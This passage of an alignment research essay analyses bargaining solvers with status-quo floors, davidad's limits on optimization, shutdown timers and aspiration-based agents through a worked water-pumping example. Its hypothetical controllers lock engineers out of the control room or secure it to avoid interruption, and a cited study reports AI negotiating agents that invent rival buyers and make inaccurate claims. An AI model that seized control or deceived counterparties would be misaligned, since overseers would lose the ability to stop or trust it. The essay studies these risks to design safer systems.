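As of late 2026, Brill's project does not appear to have published a bargaining solver with a status-quo floor, and the other five projects probably have not built one, judging by their stated topics. In the most relevant paper from Brill's project, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) instead ask which options a society should permit, and leave the choice among those options to a later step.

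Each voter gives every option a utility and sets a threshold for what they find acceptable. If the threshold is the voter's utility under the status quo, it works like a personal floor, except that other voters can override it. Under the simplest rule, society permits any option that a fixed share of voters accepts. If that share is one half, a permitted option can leave nearly half the voters below their thresholds.

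To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt a rule from the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and agree that a large enough share of the other options would be better. With ten voters and 100 options, one voter can block her nine worst options if she finds them unacceptable, and three voters with identical rankings can block 29. By contrast, a status-quo floor would let a single voter block every option that left her below it.

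Their preferred version makes the veto stronger when fewer people accept the option, and guarantees that every permitted option has the support of at least half the voters. We can try it on Gregg and Jeff, with a hundred people in Ann's position and all the thresholds set at the status quo. The two men find water for everyone unacceptable, and they agree that two of the five policies are better. To block it, they would need to number more than 60% of its supporters, but they number only 2%, so the deadlock disappears.

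But the same rule also permits the policy that punishes Gregg and gives water to everyone else. Jeff and the hundred others accept it, and with only five options, Gregg alone is too small a group to block even his worst one. If designers first applied a limit on harm, it would remove both punishment policies, and the voting rule would still permit the water. In this example, combining a limit on harm with a weak veto works better than using either alone or using a floor on utility.

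Dong and colleagues also study a rule that permits only unanimously acceptable options whenever there are any. If the thresholds are set at the status quo, the rule permits exactly the policies that pass a status-quo floor. It also recreates Gregg and Jeff's deadlock.

Their experiments give some idea of how often unanimity is possible, although the thresholds they use are not status-quo utilities. In 175 of 319 cases where people judged four AI-written answers to an ethical question, everyone accepted at least one answer. None of the 60 cases based on a survey of 301 people about who should receive a kidney had an option that everyone accepted. All 60 cases about the behaviour of self-driving cars had one, but the researchers generated those thresholds themselves.

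Niclas Boehmer, another member of Brill's team, co-wrote a broader paper, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026). It identifies points in AI development where the public could have a say, beginning with whether to build a system at all. It counts everyone affected as a stakeholder but doesn't propose a specific mechanism.

Two other papers from 2026, not necessarily connected with ARIA, come closer to the calculation that a floor requires. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* considers stakeholders who can say only whether they accept a proposed mixture of AI systems. Its method asks as few questions as possible to find a mixture that everyone accepts, or to show that there isn't one. If each stakeholder accepts whatever is at least as good as the status quo, the method finds a policy that meets a floor on expected utility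 without a full preference model for anyone. It doesn't choose among the acceptable mixtures, so a designer could take the first one found instead of maximizing a product of gains.

*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) deals with cases where no mixture satisfies everyone. In its example, a developer sends 55% of conversations to a cautious version of a chatbot and the rest to another version. Harmful replies fall to 0.46% and refusals to 9.6%, which meets a safety team's limit of 0.5% and a customer's limit of 10%. Then a regulator demands no more than 0.3% harmful replies, and no mixture meets all three limits. The developer still has to run something, and keeping the current system is an option that also violates some requirements. The paper proposes minimizing the combined size of the violations, which leaves at least one party's minimum unmet.

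## A worked water controller: does the floor limit ambition?

A method that stops at the first policy all stakeholders accept can give a very different result from one that goes on to maximize the product of their gains. The difference is easy to calculate in a small invented example where every preference model is accurate.

A controller runs pumps that draw water from a river. It can set the pumping intensity, a, anywhere from 0 to 10. Under the status quo the pumps stand idle, so a = 0. Three stakeholders care about the result:

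- **Farms** have utility a.
- **Towns** have utility 2a.
- **A village downstream** has utility 4a − a². Moderate pumping reduces its floods, but heavy pumping dries out its stretch of the river.

Everyone has utility 0 under the status quo, which is both the floor and the disagreement point unless stated otherwise. Ambition in this example is the value of a.

### What the solver chooses

Suppose first that only the farms and towns take part. Nash's rule maximizes a × 2a = 2a², which keeps rising with a, so the solver runs the pumps at their maximum of 10, and would choose 20 if they could reach it. The floor has no effect because neither stakeholder loses from more pumping. With the pumps at 10, the village, which is left out of the bargaining, ends up at 40 − 100 = −60.

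Once the village joins, the floor requires 4a − a² to be at least 0. Since 4a − a² = a(4 − a), this allows a up to 4. The solver now maximizes

a × 2a × (4a − a²) = 8a³ − 2a⁴.

The slope of this expression is 8a²(3 − a), which is positive below 3 and negative above it, so Nash's rule picks a = 3. A lottery over intensities would do no better, because it would give the farms and towns the same as its average intensity would, and give the village less.

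Adding the village cuts pumping from 10 to 3, but the floor accounts for only the drop from 10 to 4. If the designers protected everyone with a floor but bargained with only a few, they might leave the village's gains out of the product. The solver would then maximize 2a² up to the floor's limit and stop at 4, where the village's gain is 0. The bargaining rule causes the further drop to 3 because it counts the village's gains.

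That further step shrinks as more stakeholders benefit from pumping. If n stakeholders have utilities proportional to a, and the village is the only other party, Nash's rule gives a = 4(n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 3 with two stakeholders, 3.67 with ten, and 3.96 with a hundred. The village's gain falls from 3 to 1.2 to about 0.16. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives 3 however many farms and towns there are, since at that intensity every stakeholder gets three-quarters of the most it could gain within the floor.

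Davidad's version measures gains relative to a random-dictator lottery, which makes the controller more ambitious here. As dictator, the farms or the towns would choose an intensity of 4 within the floor, and the village would choose 2. The lottery is worth 10/3 to the farms, 20/3 to the towns and 4/3 to the village. Nash's rule then gives an intensity of about 3.54, which leaves the village with a payoff of about 1.6 instead of 3.

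Side payments also raise the intensity. Suppose stakeholders can pay one another, and a unit of payment is worth a unit of utility to each of them. Nash's rule, again measured from the status quo, then maximizes total utility and divides it equally. The total is a + 2a + 4a − a² = 7a − a², which peaks at 12.25 when a = 3.5, or about 4.1 each. To reach equal shares, the towns pay about 2.3 to the village and 0.6 to the farms. Payments also loosen the floor, raising the highest intensity that can leave everyone at 0 or better from 4 to 7.

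Now suppose there are no payments, and the farms and towns want no more water than a = 2 provides. Their utilities rise as before up to that point and then stay at 2 and 4. Below 2, the product is the same as before and rises with a. Above 2, it is 2 × 4 × (4a − a²), which falls as a rises, so Nash's rule picks 2, the village's favourite. Without the village, the product for the farms and towns is equally high at every intensity from 2 to 10, so the rule does not favour 2 over the others.

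A satisficer that requires at least 1 unit for each stakeholder needs a ≥ 1 for the farms and a ≥ 0.5 for the towns. For the village it needs 4a − a² ≥ 1, which holds between 2 − √3 and 2 + √3, or about 0.27 and 3.73. It therefore accepts any value from 1 to about 3.73, including the Nash solution of 3. If it also prefers the least change from the status quo, it chooses 1.

| Case | Intensity | Farms | Towns | Village |
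|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, farms and towns only | 10 | 10 | 20 | −60 |
| Village has a floor but its gains do not count | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Nash from the random-dictator lottery | 3.54 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Nash with side payments | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Nash with all three | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Nash, farms and towns satisfied at a = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Satisficer with least change | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

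### Why the floor does not work as a cap

The floor removes only the policies that leave some stakeholder below 0, and the bargaining rule still maximizes over the rest. It does not limit *a* directly, as a cap would. How much the floor removes depends on who the stakeholders are and what they want.

In the water example, pumping stays moderate because the village's interests conflict with the others', and it falls further when the farms and towns have wants that can be satisfied. A stakeholder who values the river as it is would have a similar effect. Suppose an angling club gains 2 from a fish ladder that comes with the project and loses 1 for each unit of pumping. Its utility is 2 − a, so the floor now allows pumping only up to a = 2, and Nash's rule with all four stakeholders picks about 1.4. Without the fish ladder, the club would lose from any pumping, and the floor would allow only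 a = 0.

The best argument for expecting a floor to limit ambition is that, among thousands of stakeholders, someone is likely to have an objection like the angling club's. But a controller that can compensate people can overcome many of these objections, and a more capable one can overcome more. The floor may therefore limit weak controllers most, although they are the ones that least need limiting.

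Nash's rule also has no threshold for "enough". Because rescaling utilities doesn't affect it, it picks the same intensity whether a = 3 doubles the farms' income or adds a penny to it. The satisficer's threshold of 1 does depend on the scale. Halving all the farms' utilities means the farms need a = 2 to reach it. A threshold therefore needs a meaningful unit, such as litres of water or days without flooding.

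Expressing the threshold as a share of each stakeholder's largest permitted gain would avoid the problem of units. A quarter of those gains is 1 for the farms, 2 for the towns and 1 for the village, which again allows intensities from 1 to about 3.7. But such a threshold rises as the controller gets better at managing water.

Suppose the controller becomes more capable and learns to route water so that heavy pumping does half as much damage downstream. The village's utility becomes 4a − a²/2. The floor now allows intensities up to 8, Nash's rule picks 6, and the least-change satisficer that requires a quarter of the largest gains moves from 1 to 2. All three stakeholders get twice what Nash's rule gave them before, so by their own models this is an improvement. It also takes twice as much water out of the river, which matters to anything that depends on the river but is missing from every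 stakeholder's model.

More capability does not always have this effect. When the village takes part, raising the pumps' limit from 10 to 20 changes nothing, because the solver wasn't using the top of the range. A controller that learned to mend leaking pipes might supply the same benefits with less pumping, but Nash's rule would choose the repairs only if some stakeholder gained from them.

### Davidad's direct limits on ambition

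Davidad describes separate limits on optimization in item 5 of *A list of core AI safety problems*. They start from a task bounded tightly enough that a search can find a plan that maximizes its score. The first requirement is a performance measure that has a top and a bottom, or that records only whether a catastrophe occurred. The measure should also score the whole course of events, including the controller's actions, because scoring only the final state could justify any means of reaching it.

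Bounded measures would have a large effect if the preference models also used them. Suppose each model in the water example records only whether its stakeholder has at least 1 unit. Every intensity from 1 to 3.73 then gives each stakeholder the top score, so Nash's maximizing rule ranks all these intensities equally and acts as a satisficer.

If success is yes-or-no but never certain, the controller still has a reason to keep making it more likely, and davidad points out that gaining power is a way to do this. Suppose ordinary pumping has a 97% chance of meeting everyone's needs and a spare pump raises this to 98%. Locking the engineers out of the control room, so that nobody can interrupt the pumping, raises it to 99.5%. A controller that maximizes the probability locks the engineers out. If its score stops rising at 98%, adding the spare pump scores as well as locking them out.

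The cap gives the lockout and the spare pump the same score, but it does not rule out the lockout. Davidad acknowledges that the easiest plan to find may still involve an unacceptable amount of power-seeking, so he adds the penalty for diverging from the status quo. The lockout changes more than the spare pump does, so the penalty should favor the spare pump.

*A list of core AI safety problems* does not explain how this penalty would fit with the Nash bargaining in item 13, and the water example shows that it matters where the penalty is applied. Suppose the designers subtract 0.5a from every stakeholder's utility. The farms' utility becomes 0.5a and the towns' becomes 1.5a. With only those two taking part, the product is 0.75a², and the solver still chooses 10 because the penalty has only rescaled their utilities. Subtracting a full unit for each unit of pumping would end the bargain by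 leaving the farms with nothing to gain.

The penalty works better outside the product. Taking the logarithm of Nash's product does not change which policy ranks first. If the designers then subtract the intensity a, the score for farms and towns is ln(2a²) − a, which peaks at a = 2. With the village included, the score is ln(8a³ − 2a⁴) − a, which also peaks at 2. This penalty restrains the controller even when the village has no say, which the floor could not do. But somebody has to choose the penalty's weight, and the bargaining theory gives no basis for choosing it. Halving the weight raises the chosen intensity from 2 to 4 without the village and to about 2.5 with it.

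### The challenge to the divergence penalty

Penalizing divergence from the status-quo forecast gives the controller a reason to control things unrelated to its task, to keep them in line with the forecast. Suppose the farmers all grow barley in the forecast, but the new water would lead 30% of them to switch to rice. The controller could reduce its penalty by keeping rice seed off the market.

Davidad's remedy is to make the model deliberately uncertain about what people will do, using ranges of possibilities instead of probabilities, and to limit the largest divergence that any possibility allows. He argues that the most effective way to keep this maximum low is to leave people alone.

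The penalty could favour leaving the farmers alone because the model allows that, without the AI, they might have grown either crop. If the controller forces them all to grow barley, in the worst case they would all have chosen rice, and the divergence is total. If it leaves them alone, most of them grow what they would have grown anyway. This argument requires the model to be confident that people who are left alone will mostly behave the same with the water as without it. If the model is just as uncertain about how people respond to the water, leaving them alone could also lead to total divergence in the worst case, and the penalty would not favour either policy.

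A commenter on the list raised the question with a different example, an AI that uses persuasion to drive everyone effectively insane, and doubted that anyone could specify this formally without first working out what people ought to value. Davidad replied that people would decide beforehand what the specification should contain, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans, and that the superintelligence would only have to prove that its plan meets the specification. He added that the divergence penalty and the uncertainty about human behaviour would steer the search away from propaganda. Somebody could still misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people's nervous systems respond to language.

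The commenter then asked how davidad would define divergence, and how the controller could achieve its goals without interfering when nearly everything it does will have knock-on effects. Another participant suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary, because the plan already requires global agreement, and that a time limit would make changes to people's values less likely. These suggestions may be right, but they don't define divergence.

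Part of the answer may depend on how finely the designers describe the world. A commenter on davidad's 2022 draft illustrated the plan with a policy that provably puts two strawberries on a plate and "has no other high-level effect". A measure that compares only high-level facts would ignore a changed breeze or a delayed bus. It would still have to treat the intended result as acceptable, because supplying farms with water is also a high-level change.

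Davidad has suggested a measure that would do this by comparing the controller's world only with those courses of the status quo in which the goal happens to be met. If heavy rain would give the farms enough water in one year out of ten with the pumps idle, the designers would compare the controller's results with those wet years, and green fields would no longer count as divergence. But floods in the village are also typical of wet years, so a controller that tried to match them closely would have some reason to cause a flood. The floor would be useful here because it could rule out the flood.

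He offered this measure to avoid another failure, in which the controller locks the world into a single least-harmful path. The measure penalizes a policy for guaranteeing facts that the goal doesn't require. A critic replied that people want many such facts to be very likely, because no specification captures everything they care about. If the designers forgot to mention a minimum flow in the river, for example, a policy that guaranteed one would lose points for it.

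Davidad also accepted that the most likely failure of his approach is a system that does nothing. He thought designers could still specify some valuable tasks without causing this, such as robots that install solar panels without harming animals. But those tasks might not be enough to end the period of acute risk, which was the purpose of the design.

### What a shutdown timer adds

The last of davidad's limits is a *shutdown timer*, which gives the controller a fixed term and a strong incentive to switch itself off at the end. Suppose the controller can earn at most 1 point for a week of pumping and loses 1,000 points if it fails to shut down on Sunday night. A 0.1% chance of failing loses it 1 point on average, as much as it could earn all week. If some policy is certain to shut down, the best policy must shut down with a probability of at least 99.9%.

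In a comment under *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad explains that no part of the reward depends on what happens after the deadline. The controller therefore has no reason to talk people out of enforcing the deadline, unless training has produced a policy that pursues something else. He relies on formal verification to rule that out. Unlike an off switch, the timer doesn't respond to anyone's instructions during the term. People can change course when the term ends.

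A timer limits ambition by making slow plans worthless. A dam that takes ten years to build provides no benefit within a one-week term. Power that brings benefits quickly is still attractive, as davidad acknowledges. Spending one day of a five-day term securing the control room is worthwhile if the chance of an early interruption is above about 20%. People with longer plans could also offer the controller help now in exchange for actions that benefit them later.

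So the length of the term matters a great deal. Kolly and Segerie describe a high-level policy that might run for a week and narrow policies that might run for a minute. They also want several policies to agree before anything happens, much as aircraft use redundant computers. By contrast, the 2022 draft allows the top-level policy to run for decades, which is long enough to build many dams.

A short term can also encourage a different kind of damage. If the score doesn't count anything after Sunday, the controller loses nothing by draining an aquifer that the village will need in August. A commenter raised the general objection that a time-bounded score seems to give up any guarantee about what happens afterwards. The designers could avoid this by ending the score on Sunday but requiring the proof that the village stays above its floor to cover the following summer.

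### Aspirations instead of maximization

Davidad's limits make maximization safer by changing the score. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to avoid maximization altogether. Its agents receive constraints called *aspirations*. According to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), the Open Agency Architecture helped lead Heitzig to work on agents that plan with an explicit model of the world.

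The project starts from the premise that nobody should let a highly capable AI maximize any function of the world's state or history. Its reason is that a safe function may not exist, and even if one did, people might be unable to agree on it, write it down or check that the AI follows it. Nash's rule maximizes the product of stakeholders' surpluses, which is such a function, so the premise would rule it out as well as an ordinary score.

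An aspiration restrains an agent more if it is an exact target than if it is a minimum. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024) considers an agent that must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value. A satisficer that can reach or exceed that value "would thus still be happy to maximize". Davidad's 98% cap has this weakness, because a plan with a 99.5% chance of success scores as well as one with a 98% chance.

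The agent in the post's main example is a household robot that has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It first works out what each action could lead to:

- If it walks to the market, it is sure to arrive, and can buy three apples or six.
- If it takes public transport, it has a two-thirds chance of arriving before closing time, so its expected total can be anything from two to four.
- If it stays at home, it gets none.

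The robot can hit the target by walking to buy three apples with probability 5/6 and staying at home otherwise. It can also take public transport and, on arrival, aim for an average of 3.75 apples, since two-thirds of 3.75 is 2.5. To do this, it can buy three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. The post proves that if the world model is correct and the target is attainable, repeating these steps at every stage gives exactly the right average.

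The post also shows that a correct average isn't enough for safety. An agent told to restore the world's pre-industrial temperature could toss a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The water controller could likewise give the farms an average of 2 by pumping at 10 with probability 0.2 and not at all otherwise. The village would then have an expected utility of −12, compared with 4 under steady pumping at 2.

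Dima and colleagues deal with several quantities at once, so an aspiration can include the village. If the designers ask for an expected utility between 1 and 2 for the farms and at least 3 for the village, any steady intensity from 1 to 2 qualifies, and the gamble between 0 and 10 does not. But a policy that pumps at 1.5 with probability 99% and at 10 with probability 1% also qualifies, since it gives the farms about 1.6 and the village about 3.1. To discourage such policies, Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that lead to less variable totals.

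They also show how to express limits on the probabilities of good and bad events as an aspiration. A designer could use this to turn davidad's cap into a real upper limit by asking for a chance of success between 95% and 98%. The lockout, at 99.5%, would no longer qualify. But if the safest and simplest way of running the pumps also succeeded 99.5% of the time, the controller would have to make itself less reliable. An upper limit makes more sense for a quantity that can do harm when it is large, such as the volume of water taken from the river.

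The farms and towns would have no reason to ask for an upper limit on their own supply. In both the version with aspirations and the version with a penalty, the restraint has to come from the designers or from people who would lose by heavy pumping. Dima and colleagues build any trade-offs into the set of acceptable results, but stakeholders who disagree would still need a way to choose that set. If they used Nash's rule and set the target at its answer, the controller would still pump at 3.

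### Choosing modestly above the floor

A designer could keep the floor and replace Nash's rule with one that doesn't favour larger gains, such as picking at random. Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a safety measure, because "a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way".

In the water example, a random choice does fairly well. If the controller picks an intensity uniformly at random from the range that gives everyone at least 1 unit, the average intensity is about 2.4. The expected utilities are about 2.4 for the farms, 4.7 for the towns and 3.2 for the village, so the village does slightly better than under Nash's rule. Picking from everything above the floor gives an average intensity of 2. But with only the farms and towns, the whole range from 0 to 10 is above the floor, so the average is 5, and it would double if the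 pumps could reach 20.

The result also depends on how the controller lists its options. There may be one simple way to pump at 2 and a thousand elaborate ways to pump at 9, and choosing from the list uniformly at random would nearly always pick an elaborate one. Quantilizing avoids this by starting from a trusted distribution. Suppose human operators of similar pumps choose intensities spread evenly between 0 and 2. If the controller draws from their choices and keeps only those of 1 or more, it keeps half, so no kind of harm can become more than twice as likely as it is under human operators. This protection lasts as long as the distribution stays close to ordinary practice, which may not be possible for tasks that no human has attempted.

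Choosing the least change is more predictable. If the floor is the only constraint, the controller chooses a = 0. It does something useful only when the thresholds are above the floor, and with thresholds of 1 it pumps at 1. The rule also needs a measure of change. Pumping intensity is enough in the example, but a real controller could pump at 1 through the existing channels or through a new canal, and the measure would have to distinguish the two. The commenter's question about how to define divergence therefore applies to this rule too.

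The objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer also applies here. In a footnote, *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* says that a complete rule would have to forbid causing others to maximize, but leaves this outside the project's scope. The water controller could cause such maximization by hiring a contractor who is paid by the litre. A least-change rule would discourage this if it counted the contractor's effects on the river as changes made by the controller.

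The main drawback of least change is that everyone could do better. At a = 1 the utilities are (1, 2, 3), and at a = 2 they are (2, 4, 4), so all three stakeholders would vote to raise the thresholds. Any rule that leaves gains like these unused will face similar pressure. Choosing the least change among Pareto-optimal intensities would give a = 2 with the village present. With only the farms and towns, though, the only Pareto-optimal intensity is 10, so this rule would restore the full ambition.

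A timer would let the stakeholders get some of these gains gradually. Suppose the pumps start at 1 and run for a month at a time, and each renewal can add 0.5 if nobody would be worse off than in the month before. Pumping rises to 1.5 and then to 2, where it stops, because the next step would lower the village's utility from 4 to 3.75. The stakeholders approve each step after seeing what the last one did to the river. If only the farms and towns take part, the same procedure still ends at 10, but it takes eighteen months, which gives the village time to object.

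## When the preference models are wrong

A controller can check the floor only against its preference models, so the floor guarantees only modelled utility. The worked water example assumed that every model was accurate, but one missing term in a model is enough to change the result.

### One missing term

Suppose the designers forget that heavy pumping dries out the village's stretch of the river. The village's true utility is still 4a − a², but the model of it includes only 4a, the benefit of fewer floods. The other two models are correct. Nash's rule now maximizes a × 2a × 4a = 8a³, which keeps rising with a, so the solver runs the pumps at 10. The solver calculates that the village is 40 units above the floor, but the village's true utility is −60, the same as when it was left out of the bargain.

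The satisficer that requires 1 unit for each stakeholder now accepts every intensity from 1 to 10. The village is worse off at any intensity above 4, so a uniformly random choice harms it two-thirds of the time and leaves it at −15 on average. A satisficer that chooses the smallest change still picks 1, which leaves the village at +3.

Nash's rule and the random satisficer both relied on the village's model to rule out heavy pumping. The least-change rule relied on it much less, because the term missing from the model is only 1 at a = 1 but 100 at a = 10. This advantage holds only if the model's errors grow with the size of the change. If installing the pumps fouled the village's well, a loss of 5, then pumping at 1 would leave the village at −2. The outcome also depends on the thresholds. If the farms had to have 5 units, the least-change satisficer would pump at 5 and leave the village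 at −5.

A model can also have the right form but the wrong coefficient. Suppose the village's utility is modeled as 4a − ca², where the true value of c is 1. Nash's rule then picks a = 3/c, which keeps the village at or above its floor as long as c is at least 0.75, so the model can understate the damage by up to a quarter. At c = 0.5, the pumps run at 6 and the village gets −12. This margin exists because the village's own gains count in the product, and it shrinks as more stakeholders benefit from pumping. With a hundred stakeholders whose utilities are proportional to a, understating the damage by 1% is enough to push the village below its floor.

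### How a search finds errors

The solver searches many policies, and a policy can pass the floor because it is good or because the models overestimate its value to stakeholders. Suppose every candidate policy truly leaves each stakeholder 1 unit below the floor, and each model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The check for one stakeholder wrongly passes a policy when the error is above 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With three stakeholders and independent errors, about 4 policies in 1,000 pass all the checks. With ten stakeholders, about 1 in 100 million do.

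If a bad policy has a four in 1,000 chance of passing, a search that covers a thousand policies has a 98% chance of letting at least one bad policy through. Suppose one of the thousand is good and leaves everyone 1 unit above the floor. It passes all three checks about 60% of the time, while about four bad policies also pass, so about one in eight of the policies that pass is good.

Nash's rule then selects for errors a second time, because it picks the policy with the largest calculated gains. With a single stakeholder and a thousand policies that are all truly 1 unit below the floor, the best-looking policy will appear, on average, to be 2.2 units above it. A satisficer that takes the first policy to pass the floor test avoids this second selection, though the test itself has already caused most of the harm here.

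A floor for every stakeholder adds many checks, but independent errors in the preference models also cause those checks to reject good policies. With ten stakeholders, the good policy passes only 18% of the time. With a million, a policy would need to leave each of them about 4.8 standard deviations above the floor to have an even chance of passing. A modest improvement would almost never pass, so noisy models leave the controller with either very large changes or none.

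### Errors that the models share

These low probabilities depend on the errors being independent. If one AI elicits every preference and has the same blind spot each time, a single error can get a policy past all the checks, and 16% of bad policies pass however many stakeholders there are. Even if errors are only partly shared, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two models, ten checks let through about 5 bad policies in 1,000, slightly more than three independent checks do.

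Using several AI systems helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of a hundred people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is

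k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional models could raise it above 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models with downloadable weights, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

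All three studies concern factual or evaluative judgments, and an AI that models people's preferences could behave differently. The best evidence on preferences comes from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. They then asked 1,784 of those people the same new questions, in 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes.

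These "digital twins" scored 75% on a measure where 100% is a perfect match. The same model scored 73% with no information about the person, and random answers scored 63%. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was 0.20, so the twins captured about 4% of the variation between people. Their answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented, which is the kind of shared error that lets bad policies pass every check at once.

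Two earlier tests were more encouraging. In them, twins matched people's answers about 85% to 88% as accurately as people matched their own when asked the same questions again. One test also reported a much higher correlation, but it calculated this across each person's answers to many questions. A floor depends more on differences between people, because applying it requires finding the few whom a policy would hurt.

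Some of the errors would also be unfair. The twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes, less education or strong political views. Their answers were also more accepting of technology than people's were. For example, they were more favourable to hiring by algorithm and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A floor that relied on such models could let an AI's plans through too easily, especially plans that affect the people with the least power to object.

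Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 and got no better results from GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the numbers may be out of date. The test is still useful, because designers could run it on their own preference models before using them in a bargain.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that AI predictions improved estimates of collective preferences when the sample covered less than 30%, but their accuracy varied from citizen to citizen. Such estimates could be useful for a rule that maximizes total utility, but a separate floor for each person requires each person's model to be accurate.

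### The wrong zero and the wrong scale

A stakeholder's model can be right about every policy but wrong about the status quo. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calls the disagreement point a fallback that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". In the water example, suppose the designers predict floods that would never have happened, and so put the village's utility without the pumps at −8 instead of 0. Nash's rule then raises the intensity from 3 to 4, and the village gains nothing from the pumps. If they put it at −20, the intensity rises to 5 and the village's actual utility falls to −5. If they instead overestimate it at more than 4, no intensity passes the floor.

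A preference model can also get the scale of someone's utilities wrong. Nash's rule gives the same result if the model multiplies a person's utilities by a constant, but the result can change if the model stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* that this can happen when a system learns utilities from comparisons, or when people exaggerate. In their example, two people choose a point between 0 and 1. One wants 0 and the other wants 1. Each person's cost is the square of the distance from their favourite point, or 1 if they disagree. Nash's rule picks the midpoint. If a model squares the first person's costs again, the order of that person's preferences stays the same, but Nash's choice moves to about 0.6, closer to the other person's favourite.

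If a preference model ranks outcomes correctly but gets their scale wrong, the floor still holds as long as no lotteries are involved, because any policy a stakeholder prefers to the status quo still ranks above it. The error changes only how the gains are divided. Designers could correct the scale by asking people to choose between lotteries as well as between certain outcomes, but many people find such questions hard to answer consistently.

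Gupta and colleagues propose a rule that needs no utility numbers. A mediator asks each person which direction they would most like to move from the current proposal, and gives more weight to those who are further from their favourite point. They prove that the rule gives the same result however a model stretches the utility scale, and confirm this in experiments on arranging agents in formation and dividing a stock portfolio.

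In the water example, this rule averages the three favourite intensities, which are 10 for the farms, 10 for the towns and 2 for the village. The pumps therefore run at 7.3, and the village ends up at about −24. The rule solves the problem of scale, but it has no floor. Designers could add one by asking each stakeholder whether a given intensity is at least as good as no pumping. This would limit the choice to 4 or less, and the rule would then pick 3.3. Both steps ask people to make simple comparisons, which they can probably do more reliably than estimate how many units of utility they would gain.

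### Stakeholders who misreport

People may also give false information on purpose. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargainers who choose which utilities to declare. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarizes their result as showing that each person's best strategy under Nash's rule, whatever the other person does, is to appear as willing to take risks as the rules allow.

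Suppose Ann and Ben divide ten units. Ann's true utility is the square root of her share, so each extra unit is worth less to her than the last. Ben's utility equals his share. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives Ann 3.3 units and Ben 6.7. If Ann claims that every unit is worth the same to her, she gets 5. If the rules forbid claiming that extra units are worth more than earlier ones, nobody can do better than this claim, and the two always end up with equal shares.

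With several goods, people can also lie about which ones they prefer, and no single lie is best in every situation. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) showed that one stable result is the division that a competitive market would produce if both people started with equal incomes. That would be a reasonable outcome. Kıbrıs extended this work to public goods, such as a shared water supply, but warned that lying can also lead to one outcome when everyone would prefer another.

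In the water example, each side can gain by lying alone, but both can lose if both lie. If only the village lies, and overstates the damage from pumping by half, Nash's rule picks the village's favourite intensity, 2. If only the farms lie, and claim that construction would cost them 2 units, the intensity rises to about 3.3 and the village's gain falls from 3 to 2.4. But if the village claims twice the true damage, its model shows a loss at any intensity above 2. If the farms also claim a construction cost of 2.5, no intensity passes both floors, although everyone would in fact gain from any intensity between 0 and 4.

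The floor still protects a stakeholder whose own preference model is accurate. If the village's model is accurate, lies by the farms and towns can take away its gains or end the bargain, but they can't push its utility below 0, the status-quo level. Errors in the village's own model are more dangerous to it because they can leave it worse off than the status quo.

AI representatives may exaggerate without being told to. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents across eight models and seven bargaining games. In some runs an agent received a written description of its user's preferences, and in others it could consult a simulated user during the negotiation. Agents with a user present bargained more aggressively on average. Misconduct towards the other side, such as inaccurate claims or invented rival buyers,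 became about twice as common, and the effect persisted when the user sent only neutral messages. Pan and colleagues also looked for agents that present a user's mild preference as a fixed limit. If a solver treated such a limit as a true floor, it would reject policies the user would have accepted.

People also have a good reason to hide their real limits. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested AI agents that negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a user who sets a value they must never go below. A simple rule-based agent obtained 70% of the available gains. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, the gains fell to zero, because Liu had programmed the other party to offer exactly that limit. A bargaining solver needs to know everyone's limits and would have to convince people that it won't use those limits against them.

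### People left out, and people who change

Nash's rule treats the village the same whether the village's model omits the damage from pumping or the village has no model at all. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes how someone could cause either problem deliberately. Designers could give a say only to their allies or ask loaded questions. Asking the villagers only whether they would like fewer floods, for instance, would produce the faulty model 4a. In Baum's most extreme case, someone kills everyone who holds rival views, and the AI then faithfully follows the survivors' values. A floor that covers only people alive when the system starts would not discourage this.

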